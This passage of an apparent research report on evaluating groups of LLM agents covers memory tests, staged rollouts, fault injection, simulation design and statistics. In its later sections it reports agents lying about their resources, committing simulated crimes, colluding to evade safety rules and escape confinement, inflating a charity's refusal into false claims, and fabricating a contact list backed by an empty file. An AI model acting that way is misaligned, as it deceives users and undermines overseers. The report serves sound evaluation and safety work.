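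A difference between reviewers nearly hid the agent's improvement. A reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer did. The raw average stayed flat, but the score adjusted for this difference rose by 0.53 over the whole period. Replacing a model judge with a newer version can hide a change in the same way, so the old and new judges should score some of the same material.

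The results also depend on the measure used. After a release in April, the overall score went up, but the share of interviews with a critical failure also rose by 4.7 percentage points. In a version of Zara that the firm was still testing, one reviewer's general impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the score on the detailed checklist hardly changed. A repeated test therefore needs a way to catch problems that the checklist doesn't cover.

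### Testing what an agent has stored

An agent can answer correctly and still have a dangerous memory, for instance if it keeps a password that its user asked it to delete. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on what they stored earlier. Only 27 dealt with rollback, which means undoing a bad memory entry and its consequences.

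The pilot test AOEP-v0 feeds a memory system a series of events and then examines what the system has stored. In one series, a user saves a billing detail, the system restarts and receives the same entry again, a colleague proposes a different value, and the owner asks for the detail to be deleted. Unlike an ordinary memory test, which would look only at the final answer, AOEP-v0 also checks whether the deleted value survives elsewhere, such as in a summary, and whether the person who made an entry still had permission to do so.

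It gives two main scores. One counts duties the system must actively perform, such as recording a deletion, reporting a conflict between two users or logging a rollback. The other counts checks for leaks and similar errors. A system that remembers nothing can't leak anything, so it would get a fairly good score if the two were combined.

Ding and colleagues tried seven systems on nine patterns of events:

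| System | Duties performed | Leak and similar checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that follows the protocol's rules | 15 of 15 | 41 of 41 |
| Three systems that store the full text of events | 7 of 15 each | 40 of 41 each |
| Two systems that extract short facts | 4 and 3 of 15 | 38 and 36 of 41 |
| No memory | 0 of 15 | 41 of 41 |

The three full-text systems find information in different ways but failed the same duties, because they have no place to record information such as which permissions are current. The systems that extract facts did worse because they lost some of this information when they shortened the events. The low scores are therefore partly a result of the test's design, which requires records that these systems were not built to keep. AOEP-v0 is a pilot and is not meant to rank products. It also covers only one memory system at a time, whereas in a network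 a tester would have to check whether a correction reaches every agent that copied the false entry.

### A procedure for continuing evaluation

*Beyond Static Snapshots* (Henry, 2026) proposes Grounded Continuous Evaluation, a framework with three principles. Evaluators should draw test inputs from the kinds of interaction that occur in real use. They should build small, frequent tests into training to track how abilities change. They should also use simulations to judge whole sequences of actions, including how the system recovers from mistakes.

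In the accompanying experiment, Henry trained three small models on scheduling and programming problems, and kept only answers that a program had verified as correct. Accuracy rose by 9.0 percentage points on average, but fell by 1.5 points under a rival training method. The comparison used one random seed and five problems per difficulty level, so one problem changes a level's score by 20 points. The experiment did not test the framework on deployed agents, and "continuous" here refers to testing during training. The first and third principles also apply to a live network, but other studies must supply the evidence for them there.

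Continuing evaluation of a network can start with a staged release. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) recommends that a new version first run in isolation, with disturbances such as delays and missing tools. The new version then moves to shadow deployment, where it receives live inputs while the old one still does the work. Finally, the operator activates the new version, monitors it and restores the old one if necessary. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds a stage in which the new version receives only a small share of the traffic, and the operator sets in advance the conditions for withdrawing it.

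Each stage leaves out some of the environment's response. A shadow agent takes no actions, so nothing adapts to it, and the operator measures the decoupled risk DPR. In the restaurant example, even a live trial with 5 copies would succeed, because the shortage begins only when the firm runs more than 15, so the operator has to compare results as the number of agents grows. Restoring the old version also doesn't undo what other agents stored or learned while the new version was running.

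The operator also needs a record of which agent told what to whom. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records messages between agents and can plant faults at the same points, for example by delaying a message from a planning agent to a coding agent. The record marks the planted fault, so a tester can follow its effects through the system.

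*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) recommends planting communication faults that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses planted faults to test whether investigators can find the cause of a failure from the records. Its benchmark has 275 runs across five systems, with ten types of fault and fault-free runs on the same inputs for comparison. Reid and colleagues suggest testing human supervisors in a similar way, by adding known errors to the queue of actions awaiting approval and measuring how many they catch under their normal workload.

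To find out what has changed since release, the tester repeats the original scenarios with the agent's memory empty and again with its current memory. Suppose a booking agent failed in 4% of them at first. If it still fails in 4% with an empty memory but in 10% with its current memory, the stored notes are the likely cause. If the failure rate with an empty memory has risen, someone has probably changed the model or the software. The tester can then run the agent with an empty memory in a simulated market based on recent records. A failure rate of 15% there would suggest that changes in the market are causing failures.

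Reid and colleagues recommend two comparisons, one with a fixed internal baseline and one with an updated environment. The baseline alone would be falsely reassuring, because an agent that behaves exactly as before can still fail in a new market. Changes in behavior can also be improvements, as when protective warnings spread among the agents in Microsoft's network.

Some events, such as the introduction of a new model or tool, should prompt a test ahead of schedule. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests another trigger, an automatic alarm when agents' mix of tools changes.

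The schedule below is an example for a firm that wants to deploy 100 booking agents. The numbers are invented, and a firm with more at stake would choose stricter ones.

| When | What the firm does | What makes it stop or investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Runs 50 scenarios in a simulated market, then repeats them with ten planted faults | Any payment without approval |
| Weeks 1–2 | Lets the agents propose bookings while the old service makes them | A disagreement that staff can't explain |
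| Weeks 3–8 | Lets 5 agents make bookings, then 20, then 50, for two weeks each | A failure rate more than 5 points above the previous stage |
| Week 9 | Deploys all 100 agents | The same limit |
| Every week from then on | Reviews a sample of messages and compares tool use with the previous month | An unexplained shift |
| Every 6 weeks | Repeats the 50 scenarios with current and empty memories | A rise of more than 5 points in either |
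| Every 12 weeks | Updates the simulated market from recent records and tests the agents in it | A failure rate more than 5 points above the last update |
| At once | Retests after a new model, tool or memory system, a serious incident, or a change in the marketplace's rules | Any result outside the limits above |

In the restaurant example, the firm would stop at the second live stage, where 25 agents (20 copies and 5 rivals) compete for 20 tables and a fifth of them fail. The schedule covers only what the firm itself needs to know, not any legal duties it has after release.

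### Privacy, expense and harm before detection

A full record of messages contains whatever users told their agents, so it can itself leak private information. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends removing private details and restricting access. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings such as schools, warns against letting monitoring turn into constant surveillance of individuals. But if the operator deletes too much, it may be unable to trace how a private detail spread. Fake passwords like those Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted avoid part of this problem, because software can search for them without anyone reading users' messages.

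How often a firm should test depends on the price of a test and the price of being wrong. Suppose one round costs $1,800, and each week since the last test adds $100 to the weekly loss that the firm expects from relying on old information. Testing every h weeks then costs, on average,

1,800/h + 100h/2 dollars per week.

The cost is lowest, at $600, when h = 6. Testing every 3 weeks or every 12 weeks would cost $750. In general, Zhang and Esposito give the best interval as approximately √(2c/(κq)), where c is the cost of a test, κ the cost of uncertainty and q the speed of change. If q quadruples, the firm should test twice as often.

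Tests also help only if someone acts on the results. Zara's operator received new findings about every two weeks but changed the live agent only three times in five months. Critical failures rose from 2.8% of interviews in late March to 6.3% around May 9, then fell again. The researchers estimate that the firm ran at least 32,000 interviews a week, so the peak rate corresponds to about 2,000 failed interviews a week, although some of these may have been recording faults.

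Monitoring finds rare harm slowly. Suppose 100 agents each take 20 actions a day, one action in 1,000 is harmful, and reviewers check a random 1% of all actions. The agents take an average of two harmful actions a day, but on average 50 days pass before reviewers see one, even if they recognize every harmful action they check.

Some checks can run before the agent acts. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks the retrieved notes before the model writes its answer. It caught 97% and 98% of memory-related violations in their two simulated offices, though roughly half of its alarms were false. For purchases, Reid and colleagues suggest requiring human approval above a set amount and a waiting period during which either side can cancel. These controls slow the agents down, but they can prevent losses that the next scheduled test would detect only afterward.

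## How is a scenario simulation of interacting agents built?

The schedule for the 100 booking agents relied on a simulated market, so its results can only be as reliable as that simulation. In their 2025 manual, Reid and colleagues describe simulation as the main tool for testing groups of agents before release. An agent's decisions depend on everything it has seen so far, and nobody can write out every possible history by hand.

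A small booking market, with invented figures throughout, shows the decisions involved in building a simulation. Every day at noon, five restaurants on an app each release four tables for that evening. Firms A, B and C each run 20 booking agents, one per diner, so 60 agents compete for 20 tables. Firm A wants to know what will happen to its own diners and everyone else's over a month.

### Where the system ends

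The builder first decides what to include in the simulation. Reid and colleagues' 2025 list has four parts: the environment, the agents with their tools and memories, the infrastructure that carries messages and stores shared data, and the controls. The controls are worth including even though they slow everything down, because a market that limits each agent to one request a second will behave differently from one without a limit.

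The boundary of the simulation is hard to draw because agents and the links between them can change during deployment, and Reid and colleagues list it as an open problem in their 2026 study. A workable rule is to include whatever reacts to the agents in a way that could alter the result, and to replace the rest with a simple stand-in. Card payments succeed or fail regardless of the competition for tables, so a program that approves 98% of them is enough. Rival agents should be included because they may respond to a shortage by requesting tables earlier.

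Restaurant staff are a borderline case. If agents can phone a restaurant and ask for a table that the app doesn't show, the staff's answers affect who eats there. The builder can include the staff in a few runs and see whether the results change.

### Who takes part

Firm A's own agents should run exactly as customers will get them. Reid and colleagues warn in the 2025 manual that rewording an instruction or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent. They suggest rewording the instructions without changing their meaning, to find out whether the group's behaviour depends on details that nobody thought important.

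Firm A can't copy its rivals' agents in the same way, because it doesn't have their instructions. Instead, it can write several plausible versions, such as one that accepts a refusal and one that retries every second, and run the simulated market with each.

The builder also chooses whether to run all the agents on one model or on a mix of models. Using one model makes it easier to trace a failure to that model and gives correlated failures the best chance of appearing. A mixed population is closer to a market with several suppliers, and it is the only way to learn whether agents on one model change the behaviour of agents on another. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) used both designs. It compared five populations in a simulated town, four that each ran on a single model and one that mixed all four models.

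The next step is to decide whom each agent serves, which determines where interests conflict. In the booking market, each booking agent works for one diner. Firm A has also split the job, so when a booking agent gets a table, it passes the confirmation to a service agent, which tells the diner.

The diners can be scripted or played by a language model. A scripted diner makes the same request in every run, so differences between runs must come from somewhere else. But if an agent asks whether half past nine would work, a scripted diner can't answer unless the script's author anticipated the question. A diner played by a model can answer, but the model adds another source of variation, and the simulated diner may be more patient than a real person. A sensible compromise is to fix the facts about each diner, such as the latest acceptable time, and use a model to write the diner's messages.

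### The shared environment

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulated market in which Microsoft tested how well agents resist planted instructions. Agents for consumers look for meals or building work, and agents for businesses answer their questions and make offers. A central server lets every agent register, look up the available actions, and carry them out. The market has only five actions: search, send a message, propose an order, pay, and fetch new messages. Because agents look up the list of actions while running, researchers can add a new one, such as a refund, without rewriting the agents.

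The list of actions limits which failures can occur. Suppose the real app lets agents hold a table for ten minutes before booking, and they might hold several and release most of them too late for anyone else to book. This failure cannot occur in the simulation if the simulated app has no hold action. The opposite mistake is to offer actions that the real system lacks. *Emergence World* gives its agents tools for punching, stealing and arson, and forbids their use. Its crime counts therefore describe agents that always have such tools available.

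Timing can decide the outcome too. Bansal and colleagues found that all their models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good one. If the booking simulator handles the noon requests in a fixed order, the first agents in line will get tables every day simply because of that order. The builder has to model how long each agent takes to respond, or at least shuffle the order.

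The environment can be a sandbox that the tester resets after each run, or it can include live services. Live services supply unplanned events, but they differ from run to run, and the agents can do real damage there. Akkil and colleagues supply their town with current weather and news and give agents internet access, though a researcher who wants repeatable conditions can turn this off. Firm A has little choice but to use a sandbox, because agents on the live app would take tables from real diners. It can still include some unplanned events by replaying a month of recorded demand in the sandbox.

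### Starting memories and run length

Akkil and colleagues started the agents in their town with empty memories, which gives every run the same starting point. Such a run resembles the first day of a deployment. Memories copied from live agents are more realistic, but they bring users' private data into the test. Firm A could instead run the simulated market for a month, save its complete state, and start every test from that copy. By then the agents have stored notes and formed habits, and no real diner's data is involved.

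How agents store their memories also matters. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents that must decide after every 40 actions what to add to their memory file, and condense the file when it gets too long. After enough rounds of this, the file may keep a conclusion but lose the doubts about it. If the deployed agents summarise their memories but the simulated ones keep full logs, the simulation will miss the errors this loss causes.

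A run should be long enough for the process being studied to repeat many times. For example, one noon release of restaurant reservations shows which agents get a table, but it takes weeks of releases to find out whether agents learn to ask earlier each day. The simulation can save time by skipping the hours when nothing happens, but this leaves out the waiting that continually running agents have to do.

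Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues tested this in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including a mail service and a stock-trading site. Each site plays a scripted timeline of events, whatever the agent does. A typical task is to report when a share price rises above $300. In 20 tasks the awaited event never comes, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. GPT-5.4 passed 70% of these when it could wait only by sleeping for a set number of seconds. It sometimes reported back early even though it had seen that nothing had happened. With a tool that woke it when the page changed in the relevant way, it passed at least 95%.

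The waiting method also affected the cost. In tasks of up to ten minutes, the median cost with GPT-5.4 was $1.17 with the sleep tool and $0.23 with the other method. When the same tasks were stretched to 40 minutes, the costs were $4.65 and $0.48. A simulation with a compressed clock would understate both the cost and the agents' tendency to give up. Firm A can skip the quiet hours in most of its runs, but it should keep them in a few.

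### Planting faults

An undisturbed market may run smoothly for a long time, so the tester deliberately introduces faults. Reid and colleagues (2026) recommend doing this where agents hand work to each other and where they rely on memory, searches, tools or outside services. A tester can make a helper unavailable, delay a reply, garble a message or return contradictory results, then observe whether the group contains the fault, makes it worse or recovers from it.

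Handoffs are good places for this because the receiving agent sees only the message, not what the sender saw. Agents from different organisations may also read the same message differently. For example, Reid and colleagues note that a field labelled "deadline" can mean different things to the sender and receiver, even when both follow the agreed format.

In the booking market, the tester picks the handoff inside firm A. On day 10, the simulator withholds the booking agents' confirmations for one hour. Without them, the service agent assumes that some bookings have failed and asks the booking agents to try again. Some then book a second table for the same diner, and one of the two tables stays empty that evening.

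The simulation includes the whole market so that evaluators can see what happens next. Agents at firms B and C find the tables gone sooner than usual. Some may start booking two tables to be safe, and may store this as a useful habit. The double bookings would then continue for days after confirmations start arriving on time again.

Other disturbances come from participants who misbehave. In some of Bansal and colleagues' runs, a restaurant advertised with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about its rivals or instructions aimed at customers' agents. *Emergence World* can also simulate phishing, a sudden shortage or an agent that turns against the rest. Firm A should test each disturbance separately before combining any, or it won't know which disturbance caused which effect.

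### What to measure

Total benefit is the natural starting point. Bansal and colleagues compute what a consumer i gains from a purchase j as

U_ij = V_i × F_ij − P_j.

V_i is the dollar value to the consumer of having the whole request met, and P_j is the price. F_ij is 1 if the purchase includes every requested item and feature, and 0 otherwise. An agent that buys the wrong meal therefore makes its user worse off by the full price. Adding up U_ij over all completed purchases gives the consumers' total benefit. This sum excludes the restaurants' profits, so a tester who cares about them has to track them separately.

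Suppose a table is worth $50 more than its price to the 20 diners celebrating a birthday, and $20 more to the other 40. The best possible total is 20 × $50 = $1,000 a day. If 8 tables go to birthday diners and 12 to others, the total is 8 × $50 + 12 × $20 = $640.

The next table compares an undisturbed run with one that includes the delayed confirmations. Five tables stay empty on day 10, and the diners who get in still value their tables at $32 on average.

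| Measure | Undisturbed run | Run with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | $640 a day | $480 on day 10 |
| Distribution (diners served by firms A, B, C) | 8, 7, 5 | 8, 4, 3 on day 10 |
| Spread (agents that book a second table) | 0 | 5 on day 10, then 9 on day 13, 4 of them outside firm A |
| Time to detection | – | 2 days, when a restaurant reports empty tables |
| Recovery | – | 9 days until the total is within 5% of the undisturbed run |

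On day 10, the fault in firm A's system harms the diners of firms B and C but not firm A's own diners. If firm A had measured only its own success rate, it would have found no problem.

Detection has two parts, noticing that something is wrong and finding out why. Reid and colleagues suggest using people to measure the second. In an example from the 2025 manual, agents plan a factory's production, and the tester plants one wrong figure in the demand forecast. A manager then gets the resulting plans, and the tester times how long the manager takes to trace them back to that figure. The tester also calculates how much money the error wasted on materials, overtime and transport. By the same calculation, one hour of late messages in the booking market cost diners $160 on the first day.

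A single measure can be misleading. Akkil and colleagues use eleven measures, including survival, crimes, voting and inequality. Their town with only Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits, the town's currency, and claimed to have none left when the records showed it still had some.

Those records were necessary because the model judge was unreliable. It flagged 28 deceptions in the town with mixed models. The researchers confirmed 12, found that 7 were false alarms, and could not check the other 9. Some of the flagged agents had truthfully reported a theft or a fire. In the booking market, the app's own records would settle most questions, such as who held two tables, without a judge.

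### What to compare it with

A total of $640 is 64% of the best possible result. A lottery among all 60 diners would give about a third of the tables to birthday diners and average $600, so the agents achieved only a tenth of the possible improvement over a lottery.

Bansal and colleagues built several such yardsticks into their market. One picks at random among the restaurants that serve the right dishes, another picks the cheapest of these, and a third picks at random among those that meet every requirement. A fourth finds the best restaurant for each customer. They also ran the agents with a search that always returned the three best matches. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum with this search and did worse with an ordinary one. So most of these two models' loss came from finding suitable restaurants rather than from talking to them.

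The right comparison depends on the question. To measure the effect of the delayed confirmations, firm A starts a second run from the same saved state and leaves the fault out. To measure what diners lose by having separate agents, it can give all 60 requests to one coordinator, as Paliskara and colleagues did in their experiments.

Testing whether dividing the work helps requires a comparison with a single agent that has equal resources. *MAC-Bench* (2026), a good example, compares one single-agent system with four multi-agent systems on 48 tasks in business and software engineering. Every system starts from the same reset environment, with identical instructions and tools. Each task has a limit of 5, 10 or 15 million tokens, counting every model call by every agent. Without this limit, a multi-agent system could do better just by using more compute.

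### Starting with few agents

Failures in a simulation are hard to explain if the builder starts with the whole market. Reid and colleagues recommend progressive testing, in which the tester begins in a sandbox with few agents and few permitted actions, then adds more of both as trust in the controls grows. In the 2025 manual, the stages are simplified scenarios, a realistic sandbox, a small pilot with extra supervision, and full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous stage, the tester finds out why before going on.

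Firm A could begin with three agents and one table, the same ratio of agents to tables as in the full market. In the first version, the agents can only search and book. The second version also lets them hold and cancel tables, and a later one lets them exchange messages. Firm A then increases the number of agents to 60. If agents start hoarding tables in the second version, the hold action is the most likely cause.

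However, small tests can't show that a large market is safe. In the earlier outbreak calculation, a harmful idea died out when each agent wrote to 20 others but could spread widely when each wrote to 30, which a test with three agents could not have shown. Reid and colleagues point out that pilots can also mislead, because the extra staff who watch over them may quietly fix coordination problems that return once the staff leave.

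### What existing environments can show

Researchers tested groups of artificial agents before language models could serve as agents. DeepMind's Melting Pot (2021) placed trained agents in simple game worlds and tested how well they interacted with partners they had not encountered in training. Those agents chose from a short list of moves and could not hold a conversation. Google DeepMind's Concordia (2023) uses language models both as the agents and as a storyteller that decides what happens after each action.

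With a storyteller, the builder doesn't have to program every possible event. The storyteller could play the restaurant staff on the phone, but it would be a poor choice for keeping track of free tables, because it might give the same table away twice. Also in 2023, Stanford's Smallville ran a village of language-model agents for up to seven simulated days. In 2024, Project Sid ran large populations of agents in the computer game Minecraft.

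More recent environments differ in how much they allow to happen and how well a tester can repeat it:

| Environment | Who takes part | Useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic Marketplace | Up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents | Comparing market rules and search methods, with a known best result | No shortage of goods |
| Emergence World | Ten agents in a town for 15 days | Long-term change, and mixing models | Few runs, and a setting unlike most workplaces |
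| AI Village | 27 agents, eight hours a day | Failures nobody thought of | No control over causes |
| SentinelBench | One agent and a scripted website | Long waits | Nothing reacts to the agent |

Bansal and colleagues' market gives the clearest results about cause and effect, and they repeated each experiment five times. In one experiment, they varied the number of search results that customers' agents received. With 100 results instead of 3, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they were shown. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

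The market would need one change before firm A could use it, which is a limit on how many customers each restaurant can take. Its best possible result gives every customer the cheapest suitable restaurant, and that works only if restaurants never fill up. MAMUBench, the benchmark by Paliskara and colleagues, is closer to the booking problem in this respect because it already has shared budgets and full calendars.

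*Emergence World* is far more open-ended. Its ten agents have jobs such as engineer or conflict mediator, move between more than 40 places and choose among over 120 tools. They must keep earning energy to survive, and they can change the town's rules if 70% of the voters agree. Most of the crime counts below come from Emergence AI's online summary, also titled *Emergence World*.

| Model in the town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes |
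|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| All four mixed | 3 | 352 (237 in the paper) |

The most widely repeated claim, from the company's summary, is that Claude agents that were peaceful among themselves took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. According to the paper, though, the two Claude agents there committed only three offences in 8,168 actions, and one agent committed all three. The Grok agents changed more, and in the opposite direction. They broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, so any influence from other agents was for the better.

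Crimes in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents had died by then, according to the company's summary. Counting crimes per living agent would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Each figure comes from one representative run. The researchers ran every version several times and report that the general pattern stayed the same, but they make no statistical claims about which model is better. They chose each company's cheaper models because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive.

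Emergence AI also ran eight simulations to test how frontier models handle cybersecurity threats. In *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, Angelo (2026) reported in September that the agents had little trouble cooperating to evade safety rules and break out of their confines. Only a comparison with a single agent would show whether cooperating helped them do this. The company has a stake in the subject, since Tech Monitor notes that it builds agents and the software that coordinates them for businesses. Tech Monitor also notes that the company presented its earlier study as evidence that such systems need stronger safeguards.

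The research initiative AI Digest runs the AI Village, which is not a controlled experiment. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer. It began with four agents working two hours a day. The agents now have their own computers, email and a shared chat, and they spend one to three weeks on a single goal, such as raising money for charity or reducing global poverty.

During the poverty project, the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic, refusal. The agents recorded the reply as a sign of interest and used it in later messages. By the end, they were telling people that the charity used their tool to check over 100 million potential beneficiaries. Nobody had planned to test how a claim becomes more exaggerated when agents keep summarising and reusing it.

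Reid and colleagues (2026) describe another case from the Village. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When it asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a fitting name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The error spread even though the agents ran on models from different companies.

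A simulation can help establish what field observation can't: how often this would happen, and whether the file, the agents' memories or their trust in one another mattered most. Firm A could run the simulation with and without an empty file called "confirmed bookings" in its agents' shared folder, then repeat both versions with the agents' memories wiped each night. In each run, it would count how many diners arrive at a restaurant that has no table for them.

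## How many runs does a simulation need, and how far can its results be trusted?

A month in the simulated booking market, with 60 agents competing for 20 tables a day, produces thousands of messages but is still a single observation for most questions about the market. If one agent tells the others on day 3 that the app is about to close, and 50 of them book extra tables in response, the log will contain 50 failures with one cause. The next run might have no such message and no failures.

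### Why the run is the unit of evidence

Pseudoreplication means counting related records as if they were independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a simulated wireless network that sends a million packets in one run. The packets all share one network layout and one set of random events, so the run is one experimental unit observed a million times. The guide recommends summarising each independent run with one number, such as the share of agents that failed, and calculating averages and error margins from those numbers.

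The size of the mistake depends on the within-run correlation ρ. It is 0 if two agents from the same run are no more alike than two agents from different runs, and 1 if all the agents in a run always succeed or fail together. With m agents per run, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent agents by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose a tester completes 20 runs with 50 agents each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 1,000 agent records provide about as much information as 93 independent ones. If 100 of the 1,000 agents failed, a tester who ignored the correlation would report a failure rate of 10%, plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. The correct margin is about 6.1 points.

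Adding agents to each run hardly helps. With 100 agents in each of the 20 runs, the tester has 2,000 records but only as much information as 96 independent records would give. Adding more agents cannot raise that figure above 100, because each run gives at most as much information as 1/ρ = 5 independent agents. Doubling the number of runs to 40, while keeping the original number of agents per run, raises the figure to 185.

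*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) measured the correlation in groups of eight copies of one model. The copies talked in pairs for 30 rounds about how to divide a budget, and answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. The correlation ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, so the design effect was at most 1.91. With 50 agents per run, a correlation of 0.129 would give a design effect of 7.3.

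The paper's main result is that copies that had talked changed their questionnaire answers more than copies that had not. But copies that used the same number of model calls to write alone changed almost as much as those that talked, and the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. A change in the average answer also doesn't show that agents in one run have become alike. The correlation ρ is more direct evidence of that, and it was modest here. It may be much higher for other outcomes. For example, if the app crashes and every agent fails at once, ρ is close to 1, and 1,000 agents provide only about as much information as 20 independent ones.

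Tests of single models have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the correct standard error on one reading exam was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent, because the exam asks many questions about each passage. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, gave each model 225 short stories 30 times each with the randomness turned off. Since the repeats were nearly identical, its analysis counts each model's 6,750 answers as 225.

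Runs are independent only if the tester generates anew for each run everything that could vary. Firm A, which is testing its booking agents in this market, might simulate one month to build up the agents' memories and start all 20 runs from a copy of them. If a bad habit formed during that month, every run would start with it. Starting four runs from each of five separately simulated months takes more computing, but it shows whether the history affects the results.

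### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose firm A completes 20 independent runs and nothing goes wrong. If a run fails with probability p, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − p)²⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

So firm A can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of runs fail. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% fail, it needs about 300 runs with no failures, or about 470 with one.

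Whether 1% is good enough depends on the scale of the deployment. If a run represents one month in one city, a failure rate of 1% means one bad month in about eight years. A firm operating in 100 cities would have, on average, one failure a month.

Studies of agent groups rarely have this many runs. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) used between 5 and 24 per setting, and five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. Comparing two versions of a market is even harder. With three runs of each version, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, so even the most extreme outcome has a two-sided p-value of 0.1. A tester needs about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 10% from one of 5%.

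Repeating a run matters even when the inputs stay the same. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents running on three leading models analysed identical financial data several times. Depending on the model, two runs reached different conclusions 12% to 20% of the time.

*When is Enough Enough?* (2026) proposes a stopping rule for simulations in general. After each run, the researcher recalculates the ratio of the outcome's variance to its average, and stops once further runs barely change this ratio. The rule suits a quantity such as the diners' total benefit, which varies from run to run. It doesn't work for a failure that hasn't happened yet, because the count is zero in every run and so has no variance.

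Reid and colleagues recommend studying rare failures by planting faults and attacks, rather than by repeating many runs under normal conditions. Suppose confirmations fail for an hour in 2% of months, and 30 of 100 runs with this fault planted end in lasting double bookings. The fault then causes lasting double bookings in an estimated 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6% of months. Without planting the fault, firm A would need 167 runs on average to see one such case. This method requires a good estimate of how often the fault occurs, and it doesn't measure double bookings from other causes.

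### What the runs cost

The groups of eight that Zheng and colleagues studied needed about 960 model calls per run, or four per agent per round. Booking agents also search and use tools, so assume ten calls per agent per day. Assume also that a call takes in 5,000 tokens at $1 per million and produces 500 tokens at $5 per million. A call then costs $0.0075, and a run takes

60 agents × 30 days × 10 calls = 18,000 calls,

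which cost $135. A run uses 99 million tokens, about twice as many as an average MAMUBench scenario does with a team of Opus 5 agents, so the assumptions are not extravagant.

| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $675 |
| 20 | 14% | $2,700 |
| 50 | 5.8% | $6,750 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $40,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $405,000 |

Running the simulation 300 times costs as much as all 21,730 single-agent attempts that Kapoor and colleagues ran for their leaderboard. If the model cost ten times as much, every figure in the last column would be ten times as high. Firm A could use a cheaper model for its rivals' agents, but they may then behave differently.

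No feasible number of runs can cover every situation, because the number of possible states of a group multiplies with each agent added. If each agent can be searching, holding a table or finished, one agent has 3 possible states, two have 9, and 60 have 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸. Even a single agent choosing from the 914 tools that Jung and colleagues searched for harmful combinations has about 5 × 10²³ possible sequences of eight tools. The harmful sequences they found typically had eight or nine planned steps.

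These numbers make the problem look harder than it is. If the 60 agents are interchangeable, only the number of agents in each state matters, which leaves 1,891 possibilities. The reduction is smaller if agents have memories, because agents with different notes are not interchangeable. A tester can also estimate how often a market fails without testing every possible state of the market. Three hundred runs without a failure support the 1% limit however many states exist, provided that the simulation produces each situation as often as the real market does. The number of states matters when someone claims that a failure cannot happen, or when an attacker is looking for the one state in which it does.

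### Simulated people are too cooperative

More runs can make the estimate for the simulated market as precise as the firm likes, but they cannot correct differences between the simulation and the real market. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides such differences into four parts: what agents observe, what they can do, how the world responds, and how the test rewards the outcome. Researchers have directly measured how simulated people affect the world's response.

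In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks. They then gave the same roles to 31 language models, while the customer-service agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

Simulated customers were more polite than real people, gave more information at once and complained less. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told one model about the differences they had found and asked it to act more like a person. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale from 0 to 100.

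*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made an agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, so Firm A can't simply subtract 14 points from its results. Replacing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

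A simulated user may favour one agent over another. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately introduced such favouritism, and it changed the agents' scores and ranks. None of the three sets of checks the study examined detected it.

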